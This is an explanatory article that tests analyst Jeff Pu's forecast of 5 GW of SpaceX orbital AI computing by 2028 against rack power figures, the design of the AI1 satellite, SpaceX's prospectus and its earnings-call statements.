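# Jeff Pu's forecast of 10,000 Kessel racks and 5 GW of AI computing in orbit by 2028

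## What Jeff Pu forecast, and the terms needed to read it

On 10 November 2026 Jeff Pu, an analyst at the Chinese brokerage GF Securities, forecast that SpaceX would have 5 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing in orbit by 2028. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans a satellite constellation called Starmind that would run AI computations on solar power and send the results to Earth. Pu based his total on about 10,000 racks, which are cabinets of servers that each work as one computer. The rack, code-named Kessel, is SpaceX's custom version of a machine from the chip designer Nvidia. A day later, EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* pointed out that the power he gave for one rack, times 10,000, falls short of 5 GW, at 2.8 GW on average and at most 4 GW at peak. SpaceX has not announced a target of 5 GW in orbit.

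### Pu and his record

GF Securities is a Guangzhou brokerage that serves companies, financial institutions and wealthy families. According to its press release *智見遠方 匯啟新程 廣發証券-智匯企業家辦公室2週年客戶高峰論壇在穗舉辦* (2026), nearly 7,000 companies and institutions have used its client platform. Pu writes research notes for the firm, mostly about electronics makers. In 2022, MacRumors, a news site about Apple, reported that he was doing the same work at Haitong International Securities, a Hong Kong investment firm.

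An analyst of this kind tries to learn what factories are going to make before the company that ordered it announces it. MacRumors' *Ming-Chi Kuo* describes how Kuo, one of the best-known of these analysts, gathers information from contacts in Apple's Asian supply chain and turns it into research notes for clients. The clients are investors, who mostly want an estimate of how much business will go to the suppliers whose shares they might buy.

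Almost all of Pu's checkable forecasts concern Apple, because Apple news sites are the ones that keep track of them. Some were correct. In July 2025, according to MacRumors' *Jeff Pu*, he told clients that the coming thin iPhone would have a titanium frame and the other new models aluminum ones, and Apple announced phones with those frames in September. In August 2022 he correctly predicted that the iPhone 14 Pro would still start at 128 gigabytes of storage, when the research firm TrendForce thought Apple might double it.

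He does worse with dates. In June 2025 he predicted that the AirPods Pro 3 earphones would launch in 2026, although earlier reports had pointed to a launch within months. Apple released them that September. He had also expected Apple to start mass-producing a folding phone and a much larger 18.8-inch folding device in late 2026. By August 2025 MacRumors was reporting that the larger device could miss that date.

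He also revises his forecasts in public, which is to his credit but makes any single number he gives less reliable. He first predicted that the basic iPhone 17 would use an older chip, the A18, and later corrected this to the A19, which Apple used. AppleInsider's *Analyst who claimed iPhone 17 would use A18 backtracks* reported the correction and called him "an analyst not known for accuracy". In February 2026 he thought the iPhone 18 Pro would cost the same as its predecessor; by July, with memory chips in short supply, he thought it could cost $250 to $300 more. AppleTrack, a site that used to score people who make claims about Apple, lowered his accuracy from 71.4% to 62.5% after one September launch. That score deserves little weight because it is old and undated, and a few claims moved it by nine points.

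Pu made his two clearly successful forecasts within about two months of the product's release, when factories already had the parts. His AirPods forecast was wrong even though he made it only three months ahead, so a short lead time doesn't guarantee accuracy. With Starmind, he was forecasting one to two years ahead for a machine that nobody had yet flown.

### How analysts count racks

Manufacturers seldom publish how many AI racks they will ship next year, so analysts estimate the number from the supply chain. They ask assemblers about orders, ask makers of circuit boards, connectors and cooling parts what they have agreed to deliver, and treat factories' expansion plans as an upper limit. Orders for a component specific to one kind of rack can be converted into a rack count. A Kessel rack has nine trays of network switches, so if suppliers held orders for 90,000 such trays, an analyst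 would infer somewhat under 10,000 racks, allowing for spares. The 90,000 is hypothetical, because EconoTimes reported Pu's figure of 10,000 racks without explaining how he derived it.

A Morgan Stanley note from December 2025, which appears in Reportify's *11 月 GB NVL72 机柜情况* (2025), is a good example of such a forecast. The bank estimated each large assembler's monthly shipments of Nvidia's then-current 72-GPU racks, which added up to 27,300 for 2025. (GPUs are the processors that do most of the computing in AI.) It lowered the total from 28,000 mainly because of what one assembler, Quanta, had told investors on an earnings call. Pu's Apple notes contain similar revisions. According to AllMind AI's *Jeff Pu shares expected tech specs for the iPhone Fold*, he raised his estimate of iPhone production in the first quarter of 2026 from 56 million to 59 million.

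Small corrections like these are to be expected late in the year, but earlier forecasts can be far off. Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* reported that at the start of that year, analysts who spoke to the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes cut their forecast of 2025 shipments of one such rack, the GB200 NVL72, from 50,000–80,000 to 25,000–35,000. Morgan Stanley's December figure falls inside the lower range, even though it also includes the successor model. The original forecast was therefore about two to three times too high, although it looked ahead only about a year or less and concerned racks built in established factories for ordinary buildings. Pu's 10,000 racks would be more than a third of the 2025 total, for a single customer.

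Contacts at suppliers can tell an analyst how many racks a factory will build, but not how many will be launched. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* describes Kessel as a design for both ground and orbit, so an order for 10,000 racks could be real even if most of them stayed on the ground. To estimate how many would reach orbit, Pu had to add assumptions about launch pads and flight rates, and the supply-chain method gives him no special advantage in making those.

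### Which gigawatts

A watt measures how fast something uses or produces energy. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, roughly what a small electric heater draws. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

The industry measures computing by its electricity use because chips change too fast for a count of them to mean much from one year to the next, and because electricity, along with the cooling it requires, often limits how many chips an owner can run. Prices are given in the same unit. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, estimates that Microsoft earns about $14 million per megawatt per year from the capacity it rents to OpenAI. The drawback is that a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of computation. Newer chips do more with each watt, so 5 GW of one generation can provide considerably more computation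 than 5 GW of the one before.

Pu's total would equal about five data centers the size of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which SemiAnalysis has called the first gigawatt data center. It would also be nearly three times the 1.7 GW of computing that SpaceX had installed in all its ground data centers at the end of September 2026. But it is less than the roughly 13 GW that SpaceX now expects on the ground in 2027, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), which also counted 3.6 GW under construction in November.

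The 1.7 GW is *nameplate capacity*, the rated power of the computing equipment an owner has installed, whether or not all of it is running. Some of the larger figures in circulation measure other things, such as the 20 GW of power and cooling that Musk spoke of in August 2026 for the end of 2027. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports his reasoning that GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them, so it makes sense to build that equipment early and add chips as they arrive. A ground site can therefore have a gigawatt of cooling and very few computers. A satellite has to launch with its rack because nobody is going to install one later, so its nameplate capacity counts at once and would still count on paper if the rack failed.

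Power figures also depend on whether they measure average or peak power. *Average power* is what a system draws over time, and *peak power* is the most it draws at any moment. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists the company's first satellite design, AI1, at 120 kilowatts average and 150 kilowatts peak. Ten thousand of these satellites would total 1.2 GW by average power and 1.5 GW, a quarter more, by peak power. SpaceX wants to fly them in a sun-synchronous orbit, whose plane keeps a fixed angle to the Sun, so that they can stay in almost constant sunlight. The gap between average and peak therefore presumably comes from changes in the chips' workload and hardly at all from time spent in darkness.

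Those kilowatts are the power used by the *compute payload*, meaning the computers. The solar panels have to produce more than that, because the communication lasers, the pumps and the satellite's own controls also need power, and converting electricity from one voltage to another wastes some. A constellation's total power is therefore higher when counted at the panels than at the chips. Pu's per-rack figures count power at the chips, so his 5 GW of "AI computing" ought to as well.

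Pu's 5 GW is the total in orbit by 2028, whereas Musk's goal is a launch rate. *劍指太空資料中心* (張, 2026) reports that by the end of 2027 SpaceX should be launching 1 GW a year, or about 4,500 satellites. A company that had just reached this rate would be adding about 83 megawatts a month, and might have much less than a gigawatt in orbit. Press reports confuse the two measures. 智东西's *史上最大IPO前夜，马斯克把自己的太空算力蓝图公开了* (2026), an account of a SpaceX talk in June, gives the same gigawatt once as a yearly figure and once as the total size of the fleet.

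### One rack, one satellite

Pu counted racks, which for Starmind is close to counting satellites. Kessel is based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 ordinary processors (Vera CPUs) and nine switch trays. The switches let any GPU in the rack exchange data with any other so quickly that software can treat all 72 as a single large processor, and a large AI model can spread over the whole rack. If the rack were split between two satellites, data passing between the halves would have to cross open space by laser, and much of the benefit of having 72 GPUs together would be lost.

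Putting several racks on one satellite is possible in principle, but the solar panels and the radiators, which shed the heat, would have to grow with them. AI1 already has a wingspan of 70 meters. SpaceX has always sized the satellite for one rack. In the June talk, it compared AI1's power to that of a single rack of the previous Nvidia generation, and by August, R&D World reported, AI1 was going to carry one optimized NVL72. Nvidia has since announced a smaller version for space, on 1 December. 自由時報's *輝達攜手SpaceX打造太空超級電腦* (2026) reports that it is about a third of the original's size, weighs about 500 kilograms and still has all 72 GPUs.

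So 10,000 racks in orbit means about 10,000 satellites and 720,000 GPUs.

### What "by 2028" means

"By 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and the difference matters a great deal because the constellation does not exist yet. In a post on X quoted by R&D World, Musk put the first AI1 launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028". If Pu meant by 1 January 2028, SpaceX would have at most three months to launch 10,000 satellites, or more than a hundred a day.

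Pu's "by 2028" is better read as the end of 2028 than the start, given his own timetable. According to EconoTimes, he expects suppliers to increase output "from the second half of 2027 into 2028", and racks that leave the factory in 2028 can't be in orbit when the year begins. His assumption that SpaceX's Starship rocket will already be flying twice a week in the second half of 2027 slightly supports the earlier date, but SpaceX would also want frequent flights in 2027 to prepare for a large deployment in 2028. The later date is also more generous to Pu, because it gives SpaceX between twelve and fifteen months from Musk's date for the first launch.

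## SpaceX's plans up to June 2026: a million satellites of 120 kilowatts each

### The application for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026, more than nine months before Pu's forecast, SpaceX applied for permission to build data centers in orbit, using up to one million satellites. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, in layers up to 50 kilometers thick. They would send most of their data by laser, to each other and to SpaceX's internet constellation, Starlink, which would relay it to the ground.

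A million satellites would be about a hundred times as many as Starlink had in orbit at the end of March 2026. Starlink then had about 9,600, three quarters of all active satellites that can maneuver, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its June share offering.

The million is also only an upper limit. The FCC normally requires an operator to launch half of a licensed constellation within six years and the rest within nine, and to post a bond that it forfeits if it falls behind. SpaceX asked the agency to waive both rules. The application therefore didn't commit SpaceX to a timetable, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how many satellites could be in orbit by 2028. The FCC ruled on the application only after Pu had made his forecast.

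Besides sun-synchronous orbits, SpaceX asked for orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. A satellite there collects less power because it passes through the Earth's shadow on nearly every orbit. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, it can spend more than a third of its time in shadow. The solar panels produce nothing in the dark, so the computers have to stop or run on batteries, which the panels must then recharge. SpaceX also told the FCC that it would use different versions of the satellite in different layers.

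### The merger with xAI

Fortune reported that when SpaceX filed the application, it was already considering a merger with either xAI, Musk's AI company, or Tesla, his car company. The merger with xAI took effect on 2 February and gave SpaceX the Grok family of AI models, the social network X and the Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. Until then, SpaceX had no AI business that could make full use of a million orbiting computers.

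The merger also means that SpaceX now publishes xAI's figures, which show how fast the company can add computing on the ground, where trucks can deliver racks and technicians can connect them. The nameplate capacity of its data centers rose from 0.3 GW at the end of March 2025 to 1 GW a year later. Pu's 5 GW is about seven times that 0.7 GW increase.

AI accounted for $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion that SpaceX spent on equipment and facilities in the first quarter of 2026. In May the company began renting out part of its AI computing capacity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, with a lower fee for the first two months. So when SpaceX showed investors a satellite, it already knew what a customer would pay for the kind of computing the satellite would provide.

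### AI1

SpaceX showed that satellite, AI1, on 8 June in a 30-minute video with Musk and Ian Dahl, its director of satellite engineering. Three days later it priced its shares at $135, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Tom's Hardware thought the timing was deliberate, which seems likely.

AI1 has a wingspan of 70 meters and a height of 20 meters when unfolded. Its computers can draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. TechSpot (2026) gave its altitude as 600 kilometers, near the bottom of the range in the FCC application. SpaceX also lists a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kilowatts per ton, which is the power available to the computers divided by the satellite's mass. This implies that AI1 weighs about 2.1 tons if SpaceX used peak power, or about 1.7 tons if it used average power.

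One million satellites at 120 kilowatts each make 120 GW. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives the same total and estimates that it could power tens of millions of advanced GPUs, perhaps as many as 100 million. The total is a useful indication of scale, but SpaceX never proposed to launch a million copies of AI1. The million comes from an application that allows for several designs, while the 120 kilowatts is the figure for AI1, the first of those designs, and came four months later. The total also assumes nearly constant sunlight, which satellites in 30-degree orbits would not have. The figure for one satellite is more useful for assessing Pu's forecast. Supplying 5 GW would take about 42,000 AI1s at average power, or 33,000 at peak, while Pu forecast about 10,000 racks.

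The Nvidia rack to which Musk compared AI1, the GB300, draws about 140 kilowatts, which is more than AI1 can supply on average but less than its peak. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026) also objects that a GB300 system is a tightly coupled machine, not a standalone server. How much this matters depends on the work. Operators connect thousands of racks by cable to train a large model, and in orbit all of that traffic would have to travel between satellites by laser. Answering users' questions with a finished model, called *inference*, often needs only one rack, and it is the example SpaceX's prospectus gives of work the company would move to orbit.

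In June, SpaceX had not tied the satellite to any one chipmaker. The company describes itself as "AI chip vendor agnostic" and says its design can take computing modules from any provider. Musk said only that the first version would probably use Nvidia chips, and SpaceX did not settle on an Nvidia rack until August.

He also argued that AI1 would be easier to design than a Starlink satellite. Both need solar cells and lasers, but an AI satellite can do without what he called "super complex antennas", the Miami Herald reported. Omitting the antennas does simplify the design, but AI1 has to get rid of the heat from a full rack of GPUs, which a Starlink satellite doesn't. Whether AI1 is easier overall therefore depends on how hard the panels and the radiator are to build.

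### The panels and the radiator

Above the atmosphere, sunlight brings 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. A solar panel turns some fraction of this into electricity, and that fraction is its efficiency. The area a satellite needs is therefore

area = power ÷ (1,361 W/m² × efficiency)

For 150 kilowatts at 25% efficiency, the formula gives about 440 square meters, a little more than a basketball court. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* gives a figure of about one square mile (2.59 square kilometers) of panels per gigawatt at 30% efficiency, which is close to the formula's result of 2.45 square kilometers.

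AI1's panels seem to be larger than that. Quartz (2026) reported that they are rated at 150 kilowatts in total and produce 250 watts per square meter, which implies an area of 600 square meters and an efficiency of only 18%. SpaceX may have chosen cheaper cells, or the lower efficiency could account for gaps between cells or expected radiation damage over the years. Either area is plausible for a satellite of this size, since a rectangle of 70 by 20 meters covers 1,400 square meters.

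The 150-kilowatt rating is odder, because it equals the peak draw of the computers alone and leaves no power for the rest of the satellite. Batteries presumably cover the peaks. At the average load of 120 kilowatts, 30 kilowatts would be left for the other equipment and for recharging, which looks like enough. SpaceX expects cooling to use about a tenth as much power as it does in a data center on the ground, because a satellite has no chillers or fans.

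Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away. In a vacuum a satellite can only radiate it as infrared light, which is why AI1 has a radiator, a large panel with warm liquid flowing through it. For each square meter on one side of the panel,

heat radiated = emissivity × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature of the surface in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1. At 330 kelvin (57 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each side gives off about 605 watts per square meter, or 1,210 for both sides. A radiator for 150 kilowatts needs about 124 square meters.

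A real radiator has to be bigger because it also absorbs heat. The Earth emits around 240 watts of infrared per square meter, and even a panel that is edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth picks up roughly 50 watts per square meter of this on each side. That raises the area needed to about 136 square meters. If one side faced the Sun directly and had a white coating that absorbed a fifth of the light, the satellite would need about 180 square meters. The radiator also needs slightly more area because its surface is cooler between the pipes than next to them.

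Temperature has the largest effect on the radiator's area because radiated heat rises with its fourth power. Ignoring absorbed heat, a radiator at 350 kelvin needs 98 square meters and one at 300 kelvin needs 181. The chips limit how hot the radiator can run, because they have to be hotter than the liquid that cools them and they fail if they get too hot.

The radiator can be much smaller than the solar panels, perhaps a quarter of their area, so its size doesn't justify the common objection that orbital data centers would be too hard to cool. Its weight is a more serious problem. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives an engineering estimate that can be applied to AI1. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, a radiator for 150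 kilowatts would weigh 11.5 tons, more than five times as much as the whole of AI1. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels and special coatings could raise the rate to between 170 and 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the radiator's weight to between 420 and 880 kilograms.

That would fit, with little to spare. Suppose AI1 weighs 2.1 tons and carries a 500-kilogram rack, the weight of the space version that Nvidia has since announced. After the rack and the radiator, between 0.8 and 1.2 tons would remain for everything else, including 600 square meters of solar panels. Even if the panels took all of it, they could weigh at most about 1.3 to 2 kilograms per square meter. AI1's radiator may also be heavier than the ones in Forethought's estimate. Those are passive, while Quartz describes a liquid system with spare pump loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. Nobody has yet flown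 a radiator this light at the size an orbital data center needs, so SpaceX's 70 kilowatts per ton, though physically possible, depends on hardware that is unproven in space.

In return, the panels collect much more energy than they would on the ground. SpaceX says they collect more than five times as much per unit of area. Forethought estimates three to five times as much as at a good site on Earth, which is where a company would build a solar farm.

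### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX wrote in the prospectus it filed on 3 June that it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". The prospectus is a better guide to timing than the video, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus.

SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch 100 GW of computing every year. It estimated that this would take thousands of launches and about a million metric tons of satellites annually, with each ton supporting more than 100 kilowatts. That is about 450 times the 2,213 tons its rockets carried to orbit in 2025. Musk had used nearly the same numbers in an earlier post, quoted by The Space Review, in which he reached 100 GW from a million tons of satellites a year at 100 kilowatts per satellite. His calculation works only if each satellite weighs one ton. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton, 100 GW would need about 1.4 million tons.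 SpaceX set no date for the goal and wrote that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

Reuters reported the warnings in April, before the prospectus was public, citing a confidential draft in which SpaceX said its orbital plans rested on "unproven technologies" that "may not achieve commercial viability". The Next Web contrasted this with Musk's remark at Davos in January that AI in space was a "no-brainer" and two to three years away. The two differ in tone but agree fairly well on timing, since two to three years from January 2026 is 2028 or early 2029.

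In the June version, SpaceX wrote that orbital computing had not "been proven at commercial scale, or at all". Such general language is weak evidence that the company privately doubts the plan, because US law requires companies to list their risks, and doing so also protects them from lawsuits. SpaceX also wrote that nobody had ever operated AI computing in orbit. This is slightly overstated, since a startup called Starcloud had put a single Nvidia GPU into orbit on a SpaceX rocket in November 2025.

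Some of the warnings are more specific. SpaceX wrote that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without it, the company could still launch some early satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. SpaceX also needed far more AI chips than it could then get. It had no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and bought its GPUs order by order. Terafab, the factory it hopes to build with Tesla, might not succeed. Both warnings matter for Pu's forecast, which requires frequent Starship flights and about 720,000 GPUs for orbit alone.

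SpaceX also warned that it could not easily repair a satellite, so a failed component might permanently reduce capacity, and that satellites wear out sooner than the computers inside them. A large constellation therefore needs constant replacement. Apart from early failures, this would hardly affect a total for 2028, when all the satellites would be new. SpaceX plans to run the computers on the ground before launch to find the ones that fail early.

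On 9 June, Akash Sriram of Reuters reported that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, had privately given investors an earlier target date, saying the company was aiming for a first demonstration in orbit by late 2027. His sources were two people who attended the presentations, one of whom had been at two of them. SpaceX didn't immediately respond to his request for comment.

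This is compatible with the prospectus, in which SpaceX didn't distinguish between demonstration and commercial satellites. One of the two investors thought the company had chosen 2028 to allow for delays in Starship or satellite production. Sriram noted that Starship is already years behind Musk's original targets. But Michael Monaghan, a fund manager at Founder ETFs who had not been at the meetings, told him that orbital data centers are a more bounded problem than many of Musk's other projects and so more likely to arrive on time.

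The purpose of the first satellites matters more to Pu's forecast than the difference of a few months. Shotwell and Johnsen described them as demonstrators, meant to show that the technology works before any wider commercial rollout. Engineers normally want to see how a demonstrator copes with heat and radiation before they fix the design for mass production. But according to The Decoder, Musk said in the June video that the satellite factory in Bastrop, Texas, should reach meaningful volumes by the end of 2027. The factory would then be building satellites in quantity at about the time the first ones reached orbit.

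SpaceX might well accept that risk, because it often builds hardware before it finishes testing the design. Even so, Pu's 10,000 satellites would have to follow the demonstrators within about a year. Starlink, the fastest deployment of satellites so far, began in 2019 and took until 2026 to reach a similar number.

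## August to October 2026: SpaceX adopts Nvidia's 72-GPU rack

### The announcement

On 4 August 2026, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, Musk told analysts that it would build its AI computing exclusively on Nvidia hardware because he thought Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation, was the best design. According to the transcript SpaceX (2026) published, the Starmind satellite would be "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer", and launches would start in 2027.

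In June, SpaceX was still open to any chipmaker and had told investors only in private that it might launch demonstrators in 2027. Musk now publicly gave 2027 as the launch year, but he didn't say how many satellites SpaceX would launch that year or whether the first ones would still be demonstrators.

SpaceX also plans to use the same computer in its data centers on the ground. Musk expected the satellite version to be "a radical simplification of the normal NVL72 rack" that would cost less and work better, and he saw no reason to use it only in space. Engineers normally start with a computer that works on the ground and toughen it for space, at considerable expense. Musk's reasoning is plausible, though, because a rack for orbit has to be light and have few parts that can break, which also makes it easier to build and install in Tennessee. Using it on the ground would let SpaceX find the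 design's faults where technicians can fix them, and would justify making it in quantity before any satellite was ready.

Nvidia confirmed the choice on 24 August, three weeks after the call, in a press release mostly about selling its Vera CPUs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. Nvidia (2026) wrote that the "first-generation Starmind AI satellite" would use an optimized NVL72, and that the two companies were working to adapt the system to orbit, where the limits on power, heat, bandwidth and reliability are very different. Nvidia gave no figure for the adapted system's power or weight.

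Neither company said outright that this first-generation satellite was AI1. R&D World and other outlets made that connection, and they are very likely right, since AI1 was the only Starmind satellite SpaceX had shown. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* also names AI1, but it is a weaker source because it describes "space-certified" Vera Rubin modules, and neither the SpaceX transcript nor Nvidia's release mentions this certification.

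If the satellite is AI1, there is a problem with the power.

### What the standard rack needs

An ordinary Vera Rubin NVL72 has nine switch trays and 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Liquid flows through metal plates on top of the chips and carries the heat out of the rack, so cooling doesn't depend on fans blowing air. That suits a satellite, where the same kind of liquid loop can run out to the radiator. The rack can also be cooled with liquid as warm as 45 °C, which helps keep the radiator small.

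By most estimates, the rack draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on whether the operator sets it for efficiency or speed. That is well above the GB300 rack that Musk used for comparison in June, which draws about 140 kilowatts. The new rack's power works out to 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the CPUs and switches.

The AI1 satellite's peak power of 150 kilowatts is below the standard rack's limit in both settings. It is 40 kilowatts, or about a fifth, short of the 190-kilowatt limit in the efficient setting, and 80 kilowatts, or about a third, short of the 230-kilowatt limit in the fast setting. AI1's average of 120 kilowatts is 52% to 63% of those limits, but this comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall because a rack that answers users' questions often draws less than its limit.

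A small part of the gap may disappear because solar panels produce direct current, which is what chips use. A data center receives alternating current from the grid, and the rack's power supplies lose a few percent of the power converting it to direct current. But the satellite still has to change the voltage, so avoiding that conversion can't account for 40 kilowatts.

### Three ways to fit the rack on the satellite

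SpaceX could run the chips more slowly. A chip's *clock speed* is the number of steps it takes per second, and the power it uses for computing follows approximately

power ∝ voltage² × clock speed

A slower chip also works at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed, so a small loss of speed saves a lot of power. The chips would have to slow down by about 8% to get from 190 kilowatts to 150, and by 14% to get to 120.

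Those are best cases. Some of a rack's power goes to memory, to the switches and to current that leaks through the chips even when they are idle, and slowing the clock reduces little of that power. If a third of the 190 kilowatts is fixed, the chips would have to run about 12% slower to stay under 150 kilowatts and about 24% slower to stay under 120. Chips also stop working reliably below a minimum voltage, and a rack already in its efficient setting is closer to that minimum.

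Even so, the loss of speed looks tolerable, especially for inference. When a model generates an answer, its GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so a somewhat lower clock speed slows the work by a smaller proportion.

Alternatively, SpaceX could switch some of the GPUs off or leave them out. If every GPU accounts for an equal share of the rack's 190 kilowatts, 150 kilowatts is enough for 56 of them and 120 for 45. The actual numbers would be lower, because the switches need almost as much power for 56 GPUs as for 72. This is a poor way to save power because the rack loses the memory of every missing GPU, and a large model may need the rack's full memory. Running all 72 GPUs more slowly keeps that memory available. A few spare GPUs would make sense on a satellite that nobody can repair, but that would take far fewer than 16.

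The remaining possibility is a larger satellite. If AI1 were scaled up in proportion to run the rack at a full 190 kilowatts, it would need about 760 square meters of solar panels instead of 600 and would weigh about 2.7 tons instead of 2.1. At 230 kilowatts, it would need about 920 square meters and weigh about 3.3 tons. The radiator would grow by the same proportions. SpaceX designs its own satellites and rockets, so a larger version is not out of the question, and the company had told the FCC in January that it would fly several versions.

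The evidence for slower chips is the best of the three, though it is all indirect. The standard rack already has a setting that trades speed for power, and Nvidia listed power first among the constraints it was adapting the system to. The evidence is against leaving chips out, because both companies kept the name NVL72, which refers to the number of GPUs, and the space version that Nvidia announced in December has all 72. As for a larger satellite, SpaceX's website still listed AI1 at 120 and 150 kilowatts in August, when the company chose the rack, and no revised figure has appeared since. SpaceX may have changed the design without updating the page. Neither company has said how it will close the gap.

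Even if SpaceX built every satellite large enough to run its rack at full power, 10,000 standard racks would draw 1.9 to 2.3 GW, less than half of the 5 GW in Pu's forecast.

### Ten gigawatts, on the ground

SpaceX's earnings calls included much larger gigawatt figures for computing on the ground, which can be mistaken for orbital figures because Musk discussed both within a few minutes. In August he expected more than 2 GW of computing by the end of 2026 and a total "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5" by the end of 2027. He discussed Starmind only after that and gave no figure for it.

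Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, then asked how sure Musk was of the permits, chips and turbines for 10 GW. Musk took this as a question about data centers on the ground, where turbines burn gas to generate electricity on site. He doubted that SpaceX would meet its target of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027. He thought close to 15 GW at the power plants was realistic if about a quarter of the projects ran late. Nvidia had led SpaceX to expect a "very significant percent" of Nvidia's 2027 GPUs.

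SpaceX had installed far less. It had 1.7 GW of compute capacity at the end of September, up from 1.4 GW three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

Musk raised the target anyway at the next call, on 20 October. According to 金融界's Chinese version of his remarks, *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), he was fairly confident of adding 10 GW during 2027 to the 2.5 to 3 GW he expected at the end of 2026, and said he would be surprised by a total under 13 GW. He saw a small chance of more than 20 GW.

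To reach these figures, SpaceX would have to build much faster than it has so far. It added 0.3 GW in the third quarter, and adding 10 GW in a year would take 2.5 GW a quarter, more than eight times as much. Musk said SpaceX would install about 200,000 GB300 GPUs a month for the rest of 2026 and keep up that pace in 2027, mostly with Rubin GPUs. But 200,000 Rubin GPUs a month, at 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts each, would add only 6.3 to 7.7 GW in a year. Reaching 10 GW would take 260,000 to 320,000 a month.

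Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX can reach 13 GW, even though two weeks after the call they compared that figure to all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999. By then they had identified more than 9 GW of capacity.

The 13 GW almost certainly includes no capacity in orbit. Musk introduced the October figures by saying he had put SpaceX's engineers to work on ground infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) describes the 10 GW as land-based. Musk has also said the first AI1 satellite will launch in the last quarter of 2027. Even if SpaceX had 1,000 of them running by the end of that year, they would provide an average of 0.12 GW, about 1% of the total.

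### A gigawatt in orbit holds more chips

*SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that SpaceX calculates its ground capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs it has installed by their "all-in" power draw, leaving out cooling, electrical losses and everything else in the building. In that respect, a gigawatt on the ground is comparable to a gigawatt in orbit calculated from AI1's power figures.

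A gigawatt in orbit wouldn't contain the same number of chips as a gigawatt on the ground. A gigawatt of standard Vera Rubin racks on the ground contains between 310,000 and 380,000 GPUs. If AI1 runs the same rack on 150 kilowatts, a gigawatt in orbit would contain 480,000 GPUs, and at 120 kilowatts it would contain 600,000, though they would run somewhat slower. The orbital gigawatt could do more computing, because slower chips do more work per watt. It would also need more chips, and a forecast in gigawatts doesn't show that added cost.

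It also means that using the ground figure would make an orbital total look larger. Ten thousand racks would count as 1.9 to 2.3 GW instead of the 1.2 to 1.5 GW that 10,000 AI1s can supply. Anyone adding up SpaceX's capacity on Earth and in orbit will have to use one method for both.

### No orbital figure

SpaceX gave no figure in gigawatts for orbital computing in 2027 or 2028 on the August call. In October, Musk's opening remarks covered Starship, Starlink and the ground data centers but not orbital computing. Shotwell mentioned it briefly, saying that SpaceX would begin launching Starmind satellites and a new generation of satellites for mobile phones in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors compared three transcripts of the October call and listed SpaceX's capacity targets, up to the remote possibility of 20 GW. The list has no separate target for orbit. The closest figure to an orbital target is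 still Musk's goal of reaching a launch rate of 1 GW a year by the end of 2027.

Between August and October, SpaceX raised its ground target for the end of 2027 from roughly 10 GW to 13 GW. It only repeated the same starting year for orbit.

SpaceX has a commercial reason to install racks on the ground first. Orbit's main attraction is plentiful sunlight with no need for power plant permits, which is valuable to a company that has more chips than electricity. Musk said in October that power, cooling and infrastructure were holding AI back more than chips were. But SpaceX plans to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027 for only about 10 GW of GPUs. If that works, it will have room and power on the ground for every rack it can buy. A rack sent to orbit would have to wait for a satellite and a launch, and would probably run more slowly once there. Johnsen said in August that new computing on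 the ground was paying for itself in less than a year, so a delay of even a few months is expensive.

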